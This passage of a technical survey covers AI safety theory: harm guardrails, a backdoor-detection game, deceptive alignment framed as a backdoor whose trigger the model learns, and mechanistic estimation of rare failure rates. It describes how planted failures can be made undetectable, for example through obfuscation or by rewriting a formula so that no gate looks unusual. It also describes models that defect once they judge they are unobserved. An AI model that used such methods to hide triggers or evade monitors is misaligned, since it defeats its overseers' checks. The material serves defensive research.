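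Kosoy's argument gives a reason to look for efficient learners with suitable bounds, but doesn't supply such a learner. Hubinger's objections apply to gradient descent as people use it now, and don't show that an efficient learner with the guarantee is impossible for the demonstrators people care about.

### Bounding the harm of one action

A learner can apply the same caution to predictions of harm. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) study guardrails, which are programs that block an AI system's proposed action if the risk is too high. Here, each hypothesis is a theory of the world that gives a probability that the action will cause harm. The guardrail assesses only the proposed action, so nobody has to check every possible input in advance.

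Suppose three theories have posterior weights of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the chance that starting the pump causes a flood is 0.1% under the first, 1% under the second and 50% under the third. The weighted average is about 2.8%, which is far too low if the third theory is true. A more cautious guardrail uses the highest estimate among the leading theories, defined as before. With α = 0.01, all three are leading theories and the estimate is 50%, but raising α to 0.1 excludes the third and lowers the estimate to 1%.

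Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is below δw, where w is again the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the cautious estimate is never below the true risk for any action. The proof uses the fact that the posterior weight of the true theory has probability at most δ of ever falling below δw. For independent observations from a fixed distribution, they also show that a simpler rule eventually works, which is to use the estimate from the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and harm probability. The theorem gives no bound on how much data this needs.

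They tested the guardrails on a simulated game with ten levers. A hidden string of ten bits determined the levers' average payoffs, and a payoff above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the game. With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every lever, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked few levers and usually underestimated the risk of those with a 50% chance of exploding. At intermediate values of α, it did about as well as averaging over the theories. The hidden string had 1,024 possible values, so the theorem requires α to be below about 0.00005 for 95% confidence, which is well into the cautious range.

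Even a guardrail using the true theory allowed many explosions when it permitted moves with up to a 10% risk of explosion, because 25 moves at that risk give a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to generate plausible theories, which would make the calculation feasible. This is more promising for the average than for the maximum, because averaging over 1,000 sampled theories gives a reasonable estimate. Finding a theory with posterior weight α takes about 1/α samples, and the theorem may require an extremely small α. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) accordingly proposes an AI system that averages harm estimates over plausible explanations and rejects actions that seem too dangerous. If two explanations fit equally well and only one predicts harm, the average still reflects the danger, whereas training that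 selects a single best explanation might miss it.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that pursues reward but hands control to a trusted mentor when its hypotheses suggest that pursuing reward is risky. The paper proves that the agent's average performance catches up with that of the best mentor, and that its reward-seeking policy doesn't trigger any given event with a short enough description before a mentor has. These results again assume unlimited computation, and the paper leaves computable approximations to future work.

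An efficient guardrail also has to allow for errors in its own estimates. The guardrail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) compares the odds of harm if the system answers with the odds if it stays silent. It withholds the answer if the logarithm of the odds rises by a set threshold, which is chosen conservatively to leave a margin for estimation error. A threshold of 2.3, for example, would block an answer that raises the chance of harm from 0.1% to 1%. The margin protects against errors smaller than itself, so someone still has to bound the errors on the answers that matter. Bengio and colleagues warn that an agent might learn to find loopholes in the risk estimator. It would then tend to propose the answers on which the errors are largest.

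## Detecting a planted failure

The guarantees for cautious imitators and guardrails assume unlimited computation, and nobody knows how far they hold for an efficient learner. More is known about a narrower problem, in which someone has altered a model so that it fails on a particular input, called the trigger. A defender who sees the model and one input must tell whether that input is the trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) modeled this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* and worked out when a defender with unlimited computation can win and when an efficient defender can.

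The defender sees an input because detecting a planted failure from the model alone may be infeasible. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) recounts a 2022 result that, if standard cryptography is secure, an attacker can sometimes plant a failure in a model so that no efficient auditor can tell it from an unaltered one. An operator who checks each input as it arrives doesn't need to know beforehand whether the model was altered.

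### The game

The game concerns functions that turn n bits into a 0 or a 1, like the pump classifier with n = 100. Both players know which class of functions F is allowed, such as all circuits up to a certain size. The game then goes as follows:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an input distribution D and an original function f from F.
2. Chance draws the trigger x* from D.
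3. The attacker sees x* and chooses an altered function f* from F. It must disagree with f on x*, and it may disagree with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input from D, or f* with x*.
5. The defender reads the full description of the function and can draw random inputs from D, labelled by that same function. The defender then accepts or rejects.

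The defender wins by accepting the original function or by rejecting the altered function with its trigger. The defender also wins if the attacker breaks the rules in step 3. A defender who guesses wins half the time. A class is defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some defense method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

The defender sees only one of f and f*, and has no trusted source of right answers. If the function is f*, the labels come from f* too. A lower failure rate ε makes failures harder to find by random testing, but in this game it helps the defender because it forces the attacker to make a more precise change, which tends to look odd.

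If real triggers are rare, a defender that wins 99% of games can still raise mostly false alarms. Half its inputs in the game are triggers, but a million real uses might include none. If it wrongly rejects 1% of ordinary inputs, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms over those uses.

### Why chance picks the trigger

Suppose each function in F outputs 1 on exactly one of the 2^100 inputs, and D is uniform. Under the rules above, the attacker first picks f, which outputs 1 on some input a. The trigger is almost certainly a different input, on which f outputs 0. The altered function must output 1 on the trigger, and only one function in F does. So the defender will almost never be wrong if it rejects whenever the function outputs 1 on the given input.

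If the attacker chooses f after seeing the trigger x*, no amount of computation helps the defender. The attacker can choose an f that outputs 1 only on x*, and an f* that outputs 1 only on some other random input. The two functions disagree on only two inputs, and at x* the attacker has removed an exception rather than planted one. Whichever way the coin falls, the defender receives a function that outputs 1 on one random input, along with an unrelated random input, on which the function almost certainly outputs 0. The two cases therefore look exactly the same.

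An attacker who picks the trigger outright can do the same thing. The order of the steps is therefore essential to the definition, which requires that for every D and every f,

average over x* from D of [lowest chance, over all f*, that the defender wins] ≥ 1 − δ.

This guarantee is average-case over triggers and worst-case over everything the attacker chooses. A defender with δ = 1% could miss every trigger in a fixed 2% of inputs, as long as it never raised a false alarm. An attacker who could choose the trigger would pick one of those inputs.

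Goldwasser and colleagues instead let the attacker pick the input and nature pick the distribution and the correct labels. They get their guarantees by assuming that the correct labels follow a simple pattern.

### What unlimited computation can do

Whether a defender with unlimited computation can win depends on how flexible the class F is. The standard measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size d of the largest set of inputs that functions in F can label in all 2^d possible ways.

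Rules that call a pump safe when its pressure is below some limit have VC dimension 1. They can give one pressure reading either label, depending on the limit, but no such rule can call the higher of two readings safe and the lower one unsafe. Rules with both a lower and an upper limit have VC dimension 2. They can label two readings in all four ways, but they can't call the highest and lowest of three readings safe and the middle one unsafe. The functions that output 1 on exactly one input have VC dimension 1, so the complexity of F doesn't explain the defender's defeat in the example above.

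Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender can win with probability at least 1 − 15dε, and that some attacker can keep any defender's probability of winning to at most the larger of 1/2 and 1 − (d − 1)ε/2. The defender therefore does well exactly when ε is small compared with 1/d. For d = 1,000 and ε = 10^-6, the best defender loses between 0.05% and 1.5% of the time.

The defender's method is to work out what the original function would have said. With these numbers it goes like this:

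1. Draw 200,000 random inputs, labelled by the function received.
2. Use them to predict the label of the given input, without looking at the function's own answer.
3. Repeat with fresh samples a few thousand times and take a majority vote.
4. Reject if the majority disagrees with the function's own answer.

If the function is f*, each sample has at most a 20% chance of including an input on which f* and f disagree. The other samples have the same labels f would have given, so predictions from them are predictions of f. A known learning method predicts a random input's label from a sample this size with an error rate of at most d/200,000, or 0.5%. A larger sample would make the predictions more accurate, but it would also be more likely to include altered inputs. Voting compensates for the samples that include them, because with 2,000 votes, the chance that a quarter or more are affected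 is below one in 20,000. Voting doesn't help with inputs whose labels are hard to predict from nearly every sample, and these inputs account for the remaining 1.5%.

The attack that limits every defender is simpler. The attacker takes a set of inputs that functions in F can label in every possible way, gives each a probability of ε, and puts the remaining probability on one more input. The original function labels these inputs at random, and the altered function differs only in the label of x*. The defender sees random labels in both cases, so it can only guess which function it was given.

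Christiano and colleagues also give a defence that doesn't require retraining. The defender draws a random function h from F, where the probability of drawing h falls exponentially with the number of inputs on which it disagrees with the received function. The defender rejects the given input if h and the received function disagree on it. Because f and f* are close, receiving one instead of the other changes the probability of drawing any particular h by at most a factor of about 7.4, for the natural choice of settings. So if h is unlikely to give the wrong answer on x* when the defender receives f, it is also unlikely to when the defender receives f*. This defence works almost as well as voting and needs only one draw.

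### Defending and learning efficiently

The prediction method in the voting defence takes exponential time. An efficient defender must run in time polynomial in n and 1/δ. To compensate, the definition allows ε to be smaller than some fixed polynomial fraction, which limits the attacker further.

If F has an efficient PAC learner, it also has an efficient defender. The defender uses the learner to make the predictions and is otherwise unchanged. The learner needs only polynomially many examples, so when ε is small enough, most of its samples will include no altered input.

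The converse fails, at least if all programs can consult a shared random function, a common idealisation in cryptography. Let F contain 2^n functions whose outputs come from separate parts of that random function. Any two disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no permitted f* and the defender can accept everything. Yet no efficient learner can do much better than guessing, because seeing a function's values on some inputs doesn't help it compute the values on others.

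This defender wins only because attack is impossible. The example becomes less trivial if each function also has one exception, an input whose answer is stored separately in the function's description. The attacker can now always make x* the exception. The defender reads the description and rejects if the given input is the exception. It rarely rejects an original function, because a random input is very unlikely to be the exception. Christiano and colleagues call this example somewhat contrived, and it is, since the description identifies the exception. They conjecture that a one-way function could replace the shared random function. Nobody has found a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. One candidate is the class of circuits whose depth grows only with the logarithm of n. This class has no efficient learner if a problem related to factoring is hard,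 but nobody knows whether it has an efficient defender.

### What obfuscation rules out

For general circuits, the answer is no if one-way functions and an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator both exist. Such an obfuscator rewrites programs so that no efficient algorithm can tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs with the same length and behaviour. In 2021, cryptographers constructed one from well-studied hardness assumptions, so its existence is credible but still unproved.

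If both hold, polynomial-size circuits are not efficiently defendable. There is an attack that changes f only on the trigger, and no polynomial-time defender wins against it noticeably more than half the time, even though the defender has the entire circuit, can run it on any input, and is given the trigger.

The obstacle is purely computational, because ε is 2^-n and a defender with unlimited time would almost never lose. For 100-bit inputs and a class with a VC dimension of a billion, 15dε is about 10^-20. The result needs some computational assumption, because if P equalled NP, circuits would have an efficient learner and therefore an efficient defender. The conclusion is stronger than the NP-hardness of verification, which only means that each efficient auditor errs on some circuits. Here a single efficient attack defeats all efficient defenders on randomly generated circuits.

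But the theorem covers the class of circuits as a whole, and narrower classes may still be defendable. It also assumes that the defender knows nothing about how the attacker built f*. The attack uses a secret key, and anyone with the key could easily detect the trigger.

### Decision trees

A decision tree reads one input bit at a time, branches according to the bit's value, and outputs the label at the leaf it reaches. The size of a tree is its number of leaves. For uniform inputs, Christiano and colleagues found a defence for polynomial-size trees that takes no longer than running the tree once. The defender counts how many different bits the tree reads on the input and rejects if the count is too high.

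Suppose each tree has at most s leaves. If a tree reads k different bits on the way to a leaf, a fraction 2^-k of uniform inputs reaches that leaf. The defender rejects when 2^-k ≤ δ/s, and the theorem requires ε < δ²/s². For trees with up to 20 leaves and δ = 0.1, the cutoff δ/s is 0.005, so the defender rejects if the tree reads eight or more different bits, and ε must be below 0.000025.

Suppose the original tree for the pump first reads whether the inlet valve is open. If the valve is closed, the tree outputs "not safe". If it is open, the tree reads whether the motor is overheating, and outputs "not safe" if it is and "safe to start" otherwise. This tree has three leaves and reads at most two bits. Let the trigger describe a pump with an open valve and an overheating motor. The attacker wants the tree to output "safe to start" on the trigger, but relabeling the leaf it reaches would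 change the output on a quarter of all inputs. So the attacker adds 14 tests below that leaf, each comparing one more bit with the trigger's, and changes the output only if all 14 match. The new tree has 17 leaves and differs from the original on 2^-16 of all inputs, or about 0.000015, which the rules allow. But it reads 16 bits on the trigger, so the defender rejects it.

No other alteration would do much better. Suppose the original tree reads j bits on x* and the altered tree reads k. All inputs that agree with x* on those bits reach the same two leaves, so the trees disagree on every one of them. These inputs make up at least 2^-(j+k) of all inputs. That fraction has to be below 0.000025, so j + k must be at least 16. If j is at most seven, k is at least nine, and the defender rejects.

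Since the trigger is random, j is usually at most seven. A leaf where the tree has read eight or more bits receives less than 0.5% of inputs, and a tree has at most 20 leaves, so these leaves together receive less than 10%. For the same reason, the defender wrongly rejects an original tree less than 10% of the time.

An attacker who could choose the trigger would easily beat this defence. For example, the original tree might output "not safe" only if 19 particular warning bits are all 1, which takes exactly 20 leaves. The attacker picks a trigger input in which all 19 bits are 1 and replaces the tree with one that always outputs "safe to start". The defender accepts the new tree because it reads no bits.

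Learning a decision tree takes much more work than running it once. As far as Christiano and colleagues know, nobody has found an efficient learner for polynomial-size trees from uniform random examples alone. Efficient learners exist if they can choose the inputs, and a defender who has the tree can let them do so, but they generally need a number of queries at least proportional to n. Running the tree once and counting the bits it reads takes less work, but this defence relies on the bits being independent. If the 14 extra bits in the example nearly always had the same values whenever the motor was overheating, reading them would hardly narrow down the inputs, and a high count would no longer be a sign of a rare input.

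### Looking at how the answer arises

Christiano and colleagues call the tree defence mechanistic because it examines how the function computes its answer on the given input instead of relearning the function. Ideally, the same approach would work for Boolean formulas, which are circuits where each gate feeds only one other gate. The defender could check whether any gate receives a combination of values that would be very unusual for a random input.

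Thomas Read found an example that defeats this check. The original formula outputs 1 when the last two bits are both 1. The altered formula differs only in that it also outputs 1 on the trigger, a string of n − 1 ones followed by a zero. The obvious way to write the altered formula includes a test for whether the first n − 1 bits are all 1. The defender would notice this test because it passes on only one input in 2^(n − 1). But Read wrote the same function so that every gate receives each combination of values on at least an eighth of random inputs, so no gate does anything unusual on the trigger. A defender might succeed by first rewriting the formula into a form that exposes the change, but no general method for this is known.

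### How the failure gets into the model

The attacker in the game can write any f* in the class. Real attackers often have less control and can only add bad examples to the training data. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) argues that obfuscation is then no obstacle to the defender. Suppose the model can learn the condition that makes an input a trigger only from the labels of its training examples. If the trained model misbehaves on triggers and behaves well elsewhere, training has learned the condition. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could run the same training and learn it too. So an attacker cannot plant a condition this way if no efficient learner can learn it.

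Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. In one version, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Given 10,000 triggers to train on, the attacker's models told new triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. In the other version, the condition depended on a secretly weighted sum of all 16 numbers. Both sides' models then stayed at about 50% accuracy, although the attacker's had memorised most of their training examples.

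Kaneko acknowledges a large gap in the argument. It assumes that the defender already has a representative sample of triggers, but the defender in the game has at most one and does not know whether it has one. In another experiment, Kaneko's defender had to find likely triggers by searching the attacked model. When a trigger had to contain ten particular strings, most runs failed to recover this condition to within 5% error from as many as 10,000 examples.

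### Planted and learned failures

The Alignment Research Center, where the game originated, is more interested in deceptive alignment than in saboteurs. A deceptively aligned model, like a downstream daemon, behaves well only until it detects signs that training is over. In the center's *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* (Hilton, 2024), f is a model that behaves well everywhere, f* is the deceptive model, D is the training distribution, and x* is an input signaling that the deceptive model can safely defect. Nobody plants this failure, and the paper explains that the attacker represents a worst-case assumption about what training might produce.

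Kaneko's argument doesn't apply here. A deceptive model's answers match the training labels, so the labels contain no information about when it will defect.

The centre sees a tension in its own analogy. An attacker without constraints always wins, but any particular constraint may be unrealistic. The game constrains the attacker with a random trigger, but a deceptive model's trigger isn't random, because it depends on the model's own reasoning about whether it is still in training.

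The condition on ε, at least, seems plausible for deceptive models. The VC dimension of a neural network is roughly its number of weights, and developers tend to use more training data for larger networks. If ε were much larger than 1/d, the deceptive model would often misbehave during training, and training would correct it. If the condition holds, a defender with unlimited computation should win, by the first theorem.

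But the voting defence would probably not work on a deceptive model. It retrains the model many times and relies on most of the new copies behaving normally on the trigger. Networks from the same training process may share a flaw, however, as in an ensemble of imitators. If most copies also defect on the trigger, the defender accepts the input. Other methods that search for a more normal function nearby may have a similar weakness. The centre worries that many of them favour deception, because strategies based on reasoning about consequences may be deeper and more general than others.

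A mechanistic defence has better prospects. A deceptive model should contain a computation that detects when an input is not from training. It would be active on the trigger and inactive on most training inputs, so a defender who could recognise this computation would not need the trigger to be random. However, examples of such defences are scarce, and decision trees are far simpler than neural networks.

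The negative theorem also has some bearing on ordinary training. Training is unlikely to produce anything like a cryptographic obfuscator, but most trained networks are still hard for people to understand. The centre suggests that a defender might overcome this difficulty by watching the training process, much as a defender with the attacker's key could win the game.

Critics object that planted failures differ from the deception that the usual arguments give reason to expect, in which a model pursues a goal in many situations and defects whenever it judges that it would succeed. Such a model might have millions of triggers with nothing in common on the surface, while the failures that researchers plant in language models often depend on a single phrase or date. One critic inferred that real deception would be easier to find and remove, since further training would probably disturb some of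 those millions of cases. Researchers who had planted such failures replied that the failures were harder to remove from larger models and from models trained to reason about deceiving their developers, both of which are closer to the feared case.

Neither side has a natural example. For the game, the number of triggers matters less than how often they occur in training, because ε can be tiny even with millions of triggers if the training data contain hardly any. The objection is a more serious problem for the random choice of trigger. If one line of reasoning lies behind all the triggers, a defender could catch all of them or miss all of them, depending on whether it recognises that reasoning. An average over independent random triggers is little guide to either case.

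Some experimenters have tried to detect misbehaviour without assuming a fixed trigger. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) looks for internal activity that is statistically unusual compared with trusted examples. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) measures how similarly two inputs engage a model's internal computations. In a language model with two planted failures, this method distinguished the failures from normal answers and from each other. However, a fixed tag in the input triggered each failure, and such a tag is a much cruder signal than a model's own judgement that nobody is watching.

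The Alignment Research Center suggests changing the game to make it more like deception. In one version, the attacker could choose the trigger, but only among inputs that meet a condition that takes a lot of computation to check. Other versions would limit the attacker's computation, show the defender a record of it, or require the original function to come from training on a data set.

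## Estimating average behaviour from a model's weights

The defenders in that game judge one input at a time. The Alignment Research Center's main project is to estimate how often a model fails across a distribution of inputs, including failures too rare for random tests to find. By the rule of three, showing that a failure rate is below one in a billion takes three billion tests without a failure. The centre hopes to estimate such low rates from the model's weights instead. The centre calls an estimate mechanistic if it follows from the model's structure and doesn't assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones.

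### Deducing a failure rate

*Competing with sampling* (Alignment Research Center, 2025) gives an example of how much sampling this could avoid. Suppose the catastrophe detector C outputs 1 only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the structure of the model, the detector and the input distribution shows that the conditions are independent, the failure probability is 10^-6 × 10^-6 × 10^-6 = 10^-18. Estimating the probability of each condition by sampling takes about a million inputs, or about three million in total, while finding a failure by random testing would take about 10^18.

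The saving depends entirely on the three conditions being independent. If they all held at once for one input in a billion, the estimate would be a billion times too low, and three million samples would almost certainly not reveal the mistake, so the evidence for independence has to come from the structure.

The same post applies the rule to outputs already observed. Suppose a model maps n bits to 0 or 1, and a crude analysis of its structure suggests that the average output is 0. Someone then runs it on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler would estimate the average at 1. The mechanistic estimate is 100/2^n, because the 100 observed outputs are known to be 1 and the others are still estimated at 0 until an explanation links them to the observed ones. For the pump's 100-bit inputs, that is about 8 × 10^-29. If the model does always output 1, the centre expects a short explanation of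 this to exist, and the estimate should rise to 1 once someone supplies it.

This would be a strange way to treat an ordinary program. It makes more sense for a model that might behave well only when it detects a test, because 100 good answers would then be little evidence that its other answers are good.

An estimator may still choose at random which inputs to examine. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) considers the fraction of whole numbers up to 2^30 that have an even number of prime factors. With no other information, one might start at one half and treat different numbers as unrelated. Suppose a check of a million random numbers finds 501,000 with an even count. Sampling would give an estimate of 50.1%. A mechanistic estimator uses the exact count for those million and assumes that half of the remaining numbers have an even count, so its estimate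 moves from 50% by only about 0.0001 percentage points. The assumption that the numbers are unrelated is unproved, but the centre claims that if it were false, there would be an argument explaining why, which one could add to the estimator.

### Rare outputs of small language models

The centre first tested such ideas on trained language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024). The study used three small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, with one, two and four layers. Each model took a string of tokens (words or parts of words) as input and output the most likely next token. Wu and Hilton wanted to estimate how often a model would output a particular token when given random strings from one of eight artificial distributions, such as hexadecimal digits or English words in random order.

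For each model and distribution, the true probability of each token was measured by running the model on about 4.3 billion random strings. From these, 256 tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5 were picked as targets. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would usually not produce the target token even once.

Two of the methods used importance sampling. They drew strings from an altered distribution that made the target token more common, then reweighted the results, much as Angell and colleagues did after altering a model's activations. One method adjusted each position in the string separately. The other changed one token at a time in a random walk, so it could also find combinations of tokens that only had an effect together.

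Another method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, didn't need to find a string that produced the target token. It recorded the model's internal activations just before the output on n random strings and split each record into two parts that were uncorrelated across the sample. It then treated the parts as independent and combined every first part with every second part, which turned n records into n² artificial ones, or 65,536 into about 4.3 billion. The estimate was the fraction of artificial records that would make the model output the target. A simpler method fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

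Both kinds of method beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling usually did best. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

which is zero when q = p. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7 and one ten times too high scores 1.4, so the measure punishes missed dangers more than false alarms. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* proposes another family of scores for the same task, on the grounds that overestimates also have a cost, because they send auditors after the wrong problems.

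Wu and Hilton were still interested in the methods that performed worse. Importance sampling, like adversarial training, has to find inputs that cause the failure, so it won't find a text that contains the factors of a large number. Combining parts of activations avoids that search, but the parts come from random samples, so the method would miss a trigger whose effect on the activations resembles nothing in those samples. Hilton's 2025 talk *Low probability estimation* describes how the centre then moved to simpler models, where it could hope to prove something.

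### One layer with numbers

The simplest mechanistic method, mean propagation, goes through a computation step by step, assuming that the inputs to each step are independent. This assumption fails for the circuit (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃), which uses x₂ twice. For random bits, each inner AND outputs 1 with probability 1/4, so mean propagation estimates that the whole circuit outputs 1 with probability 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. The true probability is 1/8, because only three bits have to be 1.

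Covariance propagation also keeps track of how pairs of quantities vary together. Suppose a tiny network reads two measurements, x₁ and x₂, which are independent and follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. It computes

z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂.

Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance (the average product of their deviations from the mean) is 0.6. The network then applies ReLU to get a₁ and a₂. For a standard normal input, ReLU has mean 1/√(2π), about 0.399, and variance 1/2 − 1/(2π), about 0.341. If the inputs have covariance r, the covariance of the outputs is

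r/4 + r²/(4π) + r⁴/(48π) + …

With r = 0.6, these three terms are 0.150, 0.029 and 0.001, and the full sum is 0.180.

The next unit computes y = a₁ − a₂ and applies ReLU again. The mean of y is 0 and its variance is 0.341 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.180, or 0.322. Treating y as normal gives an average final output of 0.399 × √0.322, about 0.227. Ignoring the covariance would raise the variance of y to 0.682 and the estimate to 0.329. The true average is 0.178.

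The remaining error comes from treating y as normal. y is exactly 0 whenever z₁ and z₂ are both negative, which happens more than a third of the time. Such errors matter more for rare events. The estimate of the average is 27% too high, but the normal approximation puts the chance that y exceeds 2 at about 0.0002, roughly a tenth of the true chance of about 0.0022.

### Tracking more than covariances

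The first-order cumulants of a set of quantities are their means, and the second-order ones are their variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order involve three or more quantities at a time. They are all zero for a normal distribution, so they describe what the normal approximation leaves out. Cumulant propagation tracks every cumulant up to some order K from layer to layer. Multiplying by weights changes the cumulants in a simple way that can be calculated exactly. For an activation function such as ReLU, the method uses a series like the one above and drops the later terms.

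*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies this method in multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and applies an activation function. For random weights and a large width n (the number of units in a layer), raising K by one divides the mean squared error by about n. In the basic version of the method, it also multiplies the computation by about n. Tracking covariances takes about as much computation as running the network n times, but is about as accurate as n² random tests, ignoring constants and the effect of depth. With a width of 256, that would give the accuracy of 65,536 tests with the computation of 256.

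Two different units in a wide random network typically have a correlation of order 1/√n, or about 1/16 when n is 256. Dropping everything after the r² term in the ReLU series then changes their covariance by less than one part in 100,000. But a unit's correlation with itself is 1, so dropping the same terms causes an error of about 3% in its variance, however wide the network is. The method therefore needs a separate correction for repeated units. When Wu and colleagues removed this correction and another for odd K, the error stopped falling as the width grew.

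### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 the centre adopted a standard for judging these methods, which is that they should do at least as well as random sampling in the same amount of time. Let M_θ be a model with architecture M and weights θ, with the catastrophe detector included, so that its output is what we want to average. Let its input have two parts, a context c and a remainder x, both strings of random bits. The matching sampling principle says that:

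For every architecture M, there is an estimator G such that
for every set of weights θ, there is an explanation π, at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that
for every tolerance ε > 0:

1. G(θ, π, c, ε) runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²).
2. E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].
3. G is mechanistic.

G may take about as long as running the model on 1/ε² random inputs, and its permitted error is what one would expect from averaging those outputs. With ε = 0.01, that is 10,000 inputs. G may depend on the architecture but not on the weights, so all information specific to the weights has to come from θ and π.

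Without the context, the principle would be too easy to satisfy, because there would be only one number to estimate and π could simply contain it. With a context, G has to make an estimate for a randomly chosen c, and π can't depend on which c is chosen. Suppose c is the first 50 bits of the pump's input. There are then about 10^15 possible contexts, each with its own failure rate. For a network with a million weights, an explanation about as long as the weights can't list all these rates, so it has to include information about how the network works.

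The error bound is an average over contexts because requiring accuracy on every context would be too strong. If c is a computer program and M runs it on x, that requirement would mean estimating the average output of any program, however hard to analyse, without an explanation of that program. As is usual with an average-case guarantee, G could be badly wrong about a context that someone chooses.

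### Why structure should be enough

Suppose mean propagation estimates a circuit's average output as 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. A sampler can detect the difference with about 10,000 tests. The centre argues that a gap too large to be chance must have a reason, and that the explanation can describe it. Perhaps the circuit uses the same bits in several places, as in the 1/16 example, or perhaps only the first ten input bits matter and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. In the second case, the explanation would list the ten bits, and G would try all the combinations.

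If there is time to try only 512 of them, G counts those and uses one half for the rest. Its typical error is then about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random tests. Knowing the structure doesn't help much when part of the answer is effectively random, so the principle requires only that G match random testing. The centre expects much larger gains on trained networks, which have a lot of structure, but the principle doesn't guarantee them.

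Matching the accuracy of sampling is of little use for rare failures. Suppose the failure rate is one in a billion in every context, and G is given as much time as a million tests take. The error bound then allows a typical error of about 3 × 10^-8, which is about 30 times the true rate, so G could satisfy it by answering zero. To estimate rare failures, G would therefore have to do better than the principle requires.

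However, the principle would cover more sophisticated sampling methods, such as importance sampling, because one can treat the whole sampling procedure as the architecture and its random choices as x. A mechanistic estimator then has to match that procedure too.

### Who chooses the weights

The principle has three versions, which differ in where the weights come from.

| Version | Source of the weights | Explanation | Error bound averages over |
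|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Chance | None | The weights |
| Every set of weights | Anyone, including an adversary | The most helpful one that exists | Contexts |
| Train and explain | A training algorithm T | Built by an algorithm E in about the same time as T | Contexts and the randomness in training |

The version for random weights follows from the general statement if the weights are treated as the context. A method that satisfies the random-weight version can still be useless for a trained network, because training produces weights that a random draw would almost never produce.

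The version for every set of weights says only that a good explanation exists. An auditor who can't find it gains nothing.

"Train and explain" is the version that developers could use. The claim is that for every training algorithm T there is an explaining algorithm E that gets the same random seed as T, takes at most a constant factor longer, and outputs π. In practice, E would follow the training run and update its explanation as the weights changed. If E took as long as T, developers would pay twice as much for the model. The centre considers this a small price for avoiding a catastrophe.

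None of the versions requires G to check that π is true. Suppose T tries many random networks and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by luck. E can observe this and report it, but there may be no short proof that G could verify. The centre thinks it could require verifiable explanations if G's allowed running time were multiplied by the length of θ. For a million 16-bit weights, that would make G 16 million times slower, which the centre doesn't expect to be practical.

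### What works for random weights

The centre first succeeded on a geometry problem. Given k random directions in n dimensions, the task is to estimate the chance that another random direction makes an angle of at most 90 degrees with all of them. This is also the chance that a one-layer ReLU network outputs all zeros. The chance would be 2^-k if the k conditions were independent, but they aren't quite, because random directions are never exactly perpendicular. For example, if two unit vectors have a dot product of 0.1, a random direction satisfies both conditions 26.6% of the time, compared with 25% if the conditions were independent.

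The centre's algorithm adds the conditions one at a time. After each one, it replaces the function built so far with the closest low-degree polynomial, and at the end it computes the polynomial's average exactly. The degree is the largest d for which n^d is at most 1/ε². With 100 dimensions and enough time for 10,000 tests, the polynomials are quadratic. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) describes related methods for other problems, including estimating how many assignments satisfy a random logical formula.

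Wu and colleagues proved a stronger result for random MLPs. With a fixed number of layers and a small enough error tolerance, their best version of cumulant propagation takes time of order n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The method estimates the output of the particular network it receives, although the error bound is an average over random networks. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, but the main experiments used ReLU.

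The researchers tested networks up to 256 units wide with 2 to 12 hidden layers, using about 17 billion random inputs to find the true averages. At width 256, for the same number of arithmetic operations, the best versions had about 1,000 times less error than sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. They also often took longer to run than sampling, because the researchers hadn't optimised the code.

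The test more relevant to safety replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that outputs 1 only if its input exceeds 3, so the average output is the probability of a rare event. The method used about as much computation as 5,695 random tests, which are too few to estimate probabilities far below one in 5,695. For probabilities of about two in a million, a hundredth of that level, the method's typical error was under 30%. It still beat every alternative tried down to about two in 100 million. So at least for these networks, a mechanistic method can estimate the probability of a rare event to within a modest factor, which the matching sampling principle doesn't guarantee.

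In June 2026 the Alignment Research Center launched a public contest to improve on these results for networks of width 256 with eight hidden layers. Entrants may use any method, including sampling. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says that existing methods break down as depth grows, and that good estimates for trained networks are hard to get even when the networks are tiny.

### Training against the estimate

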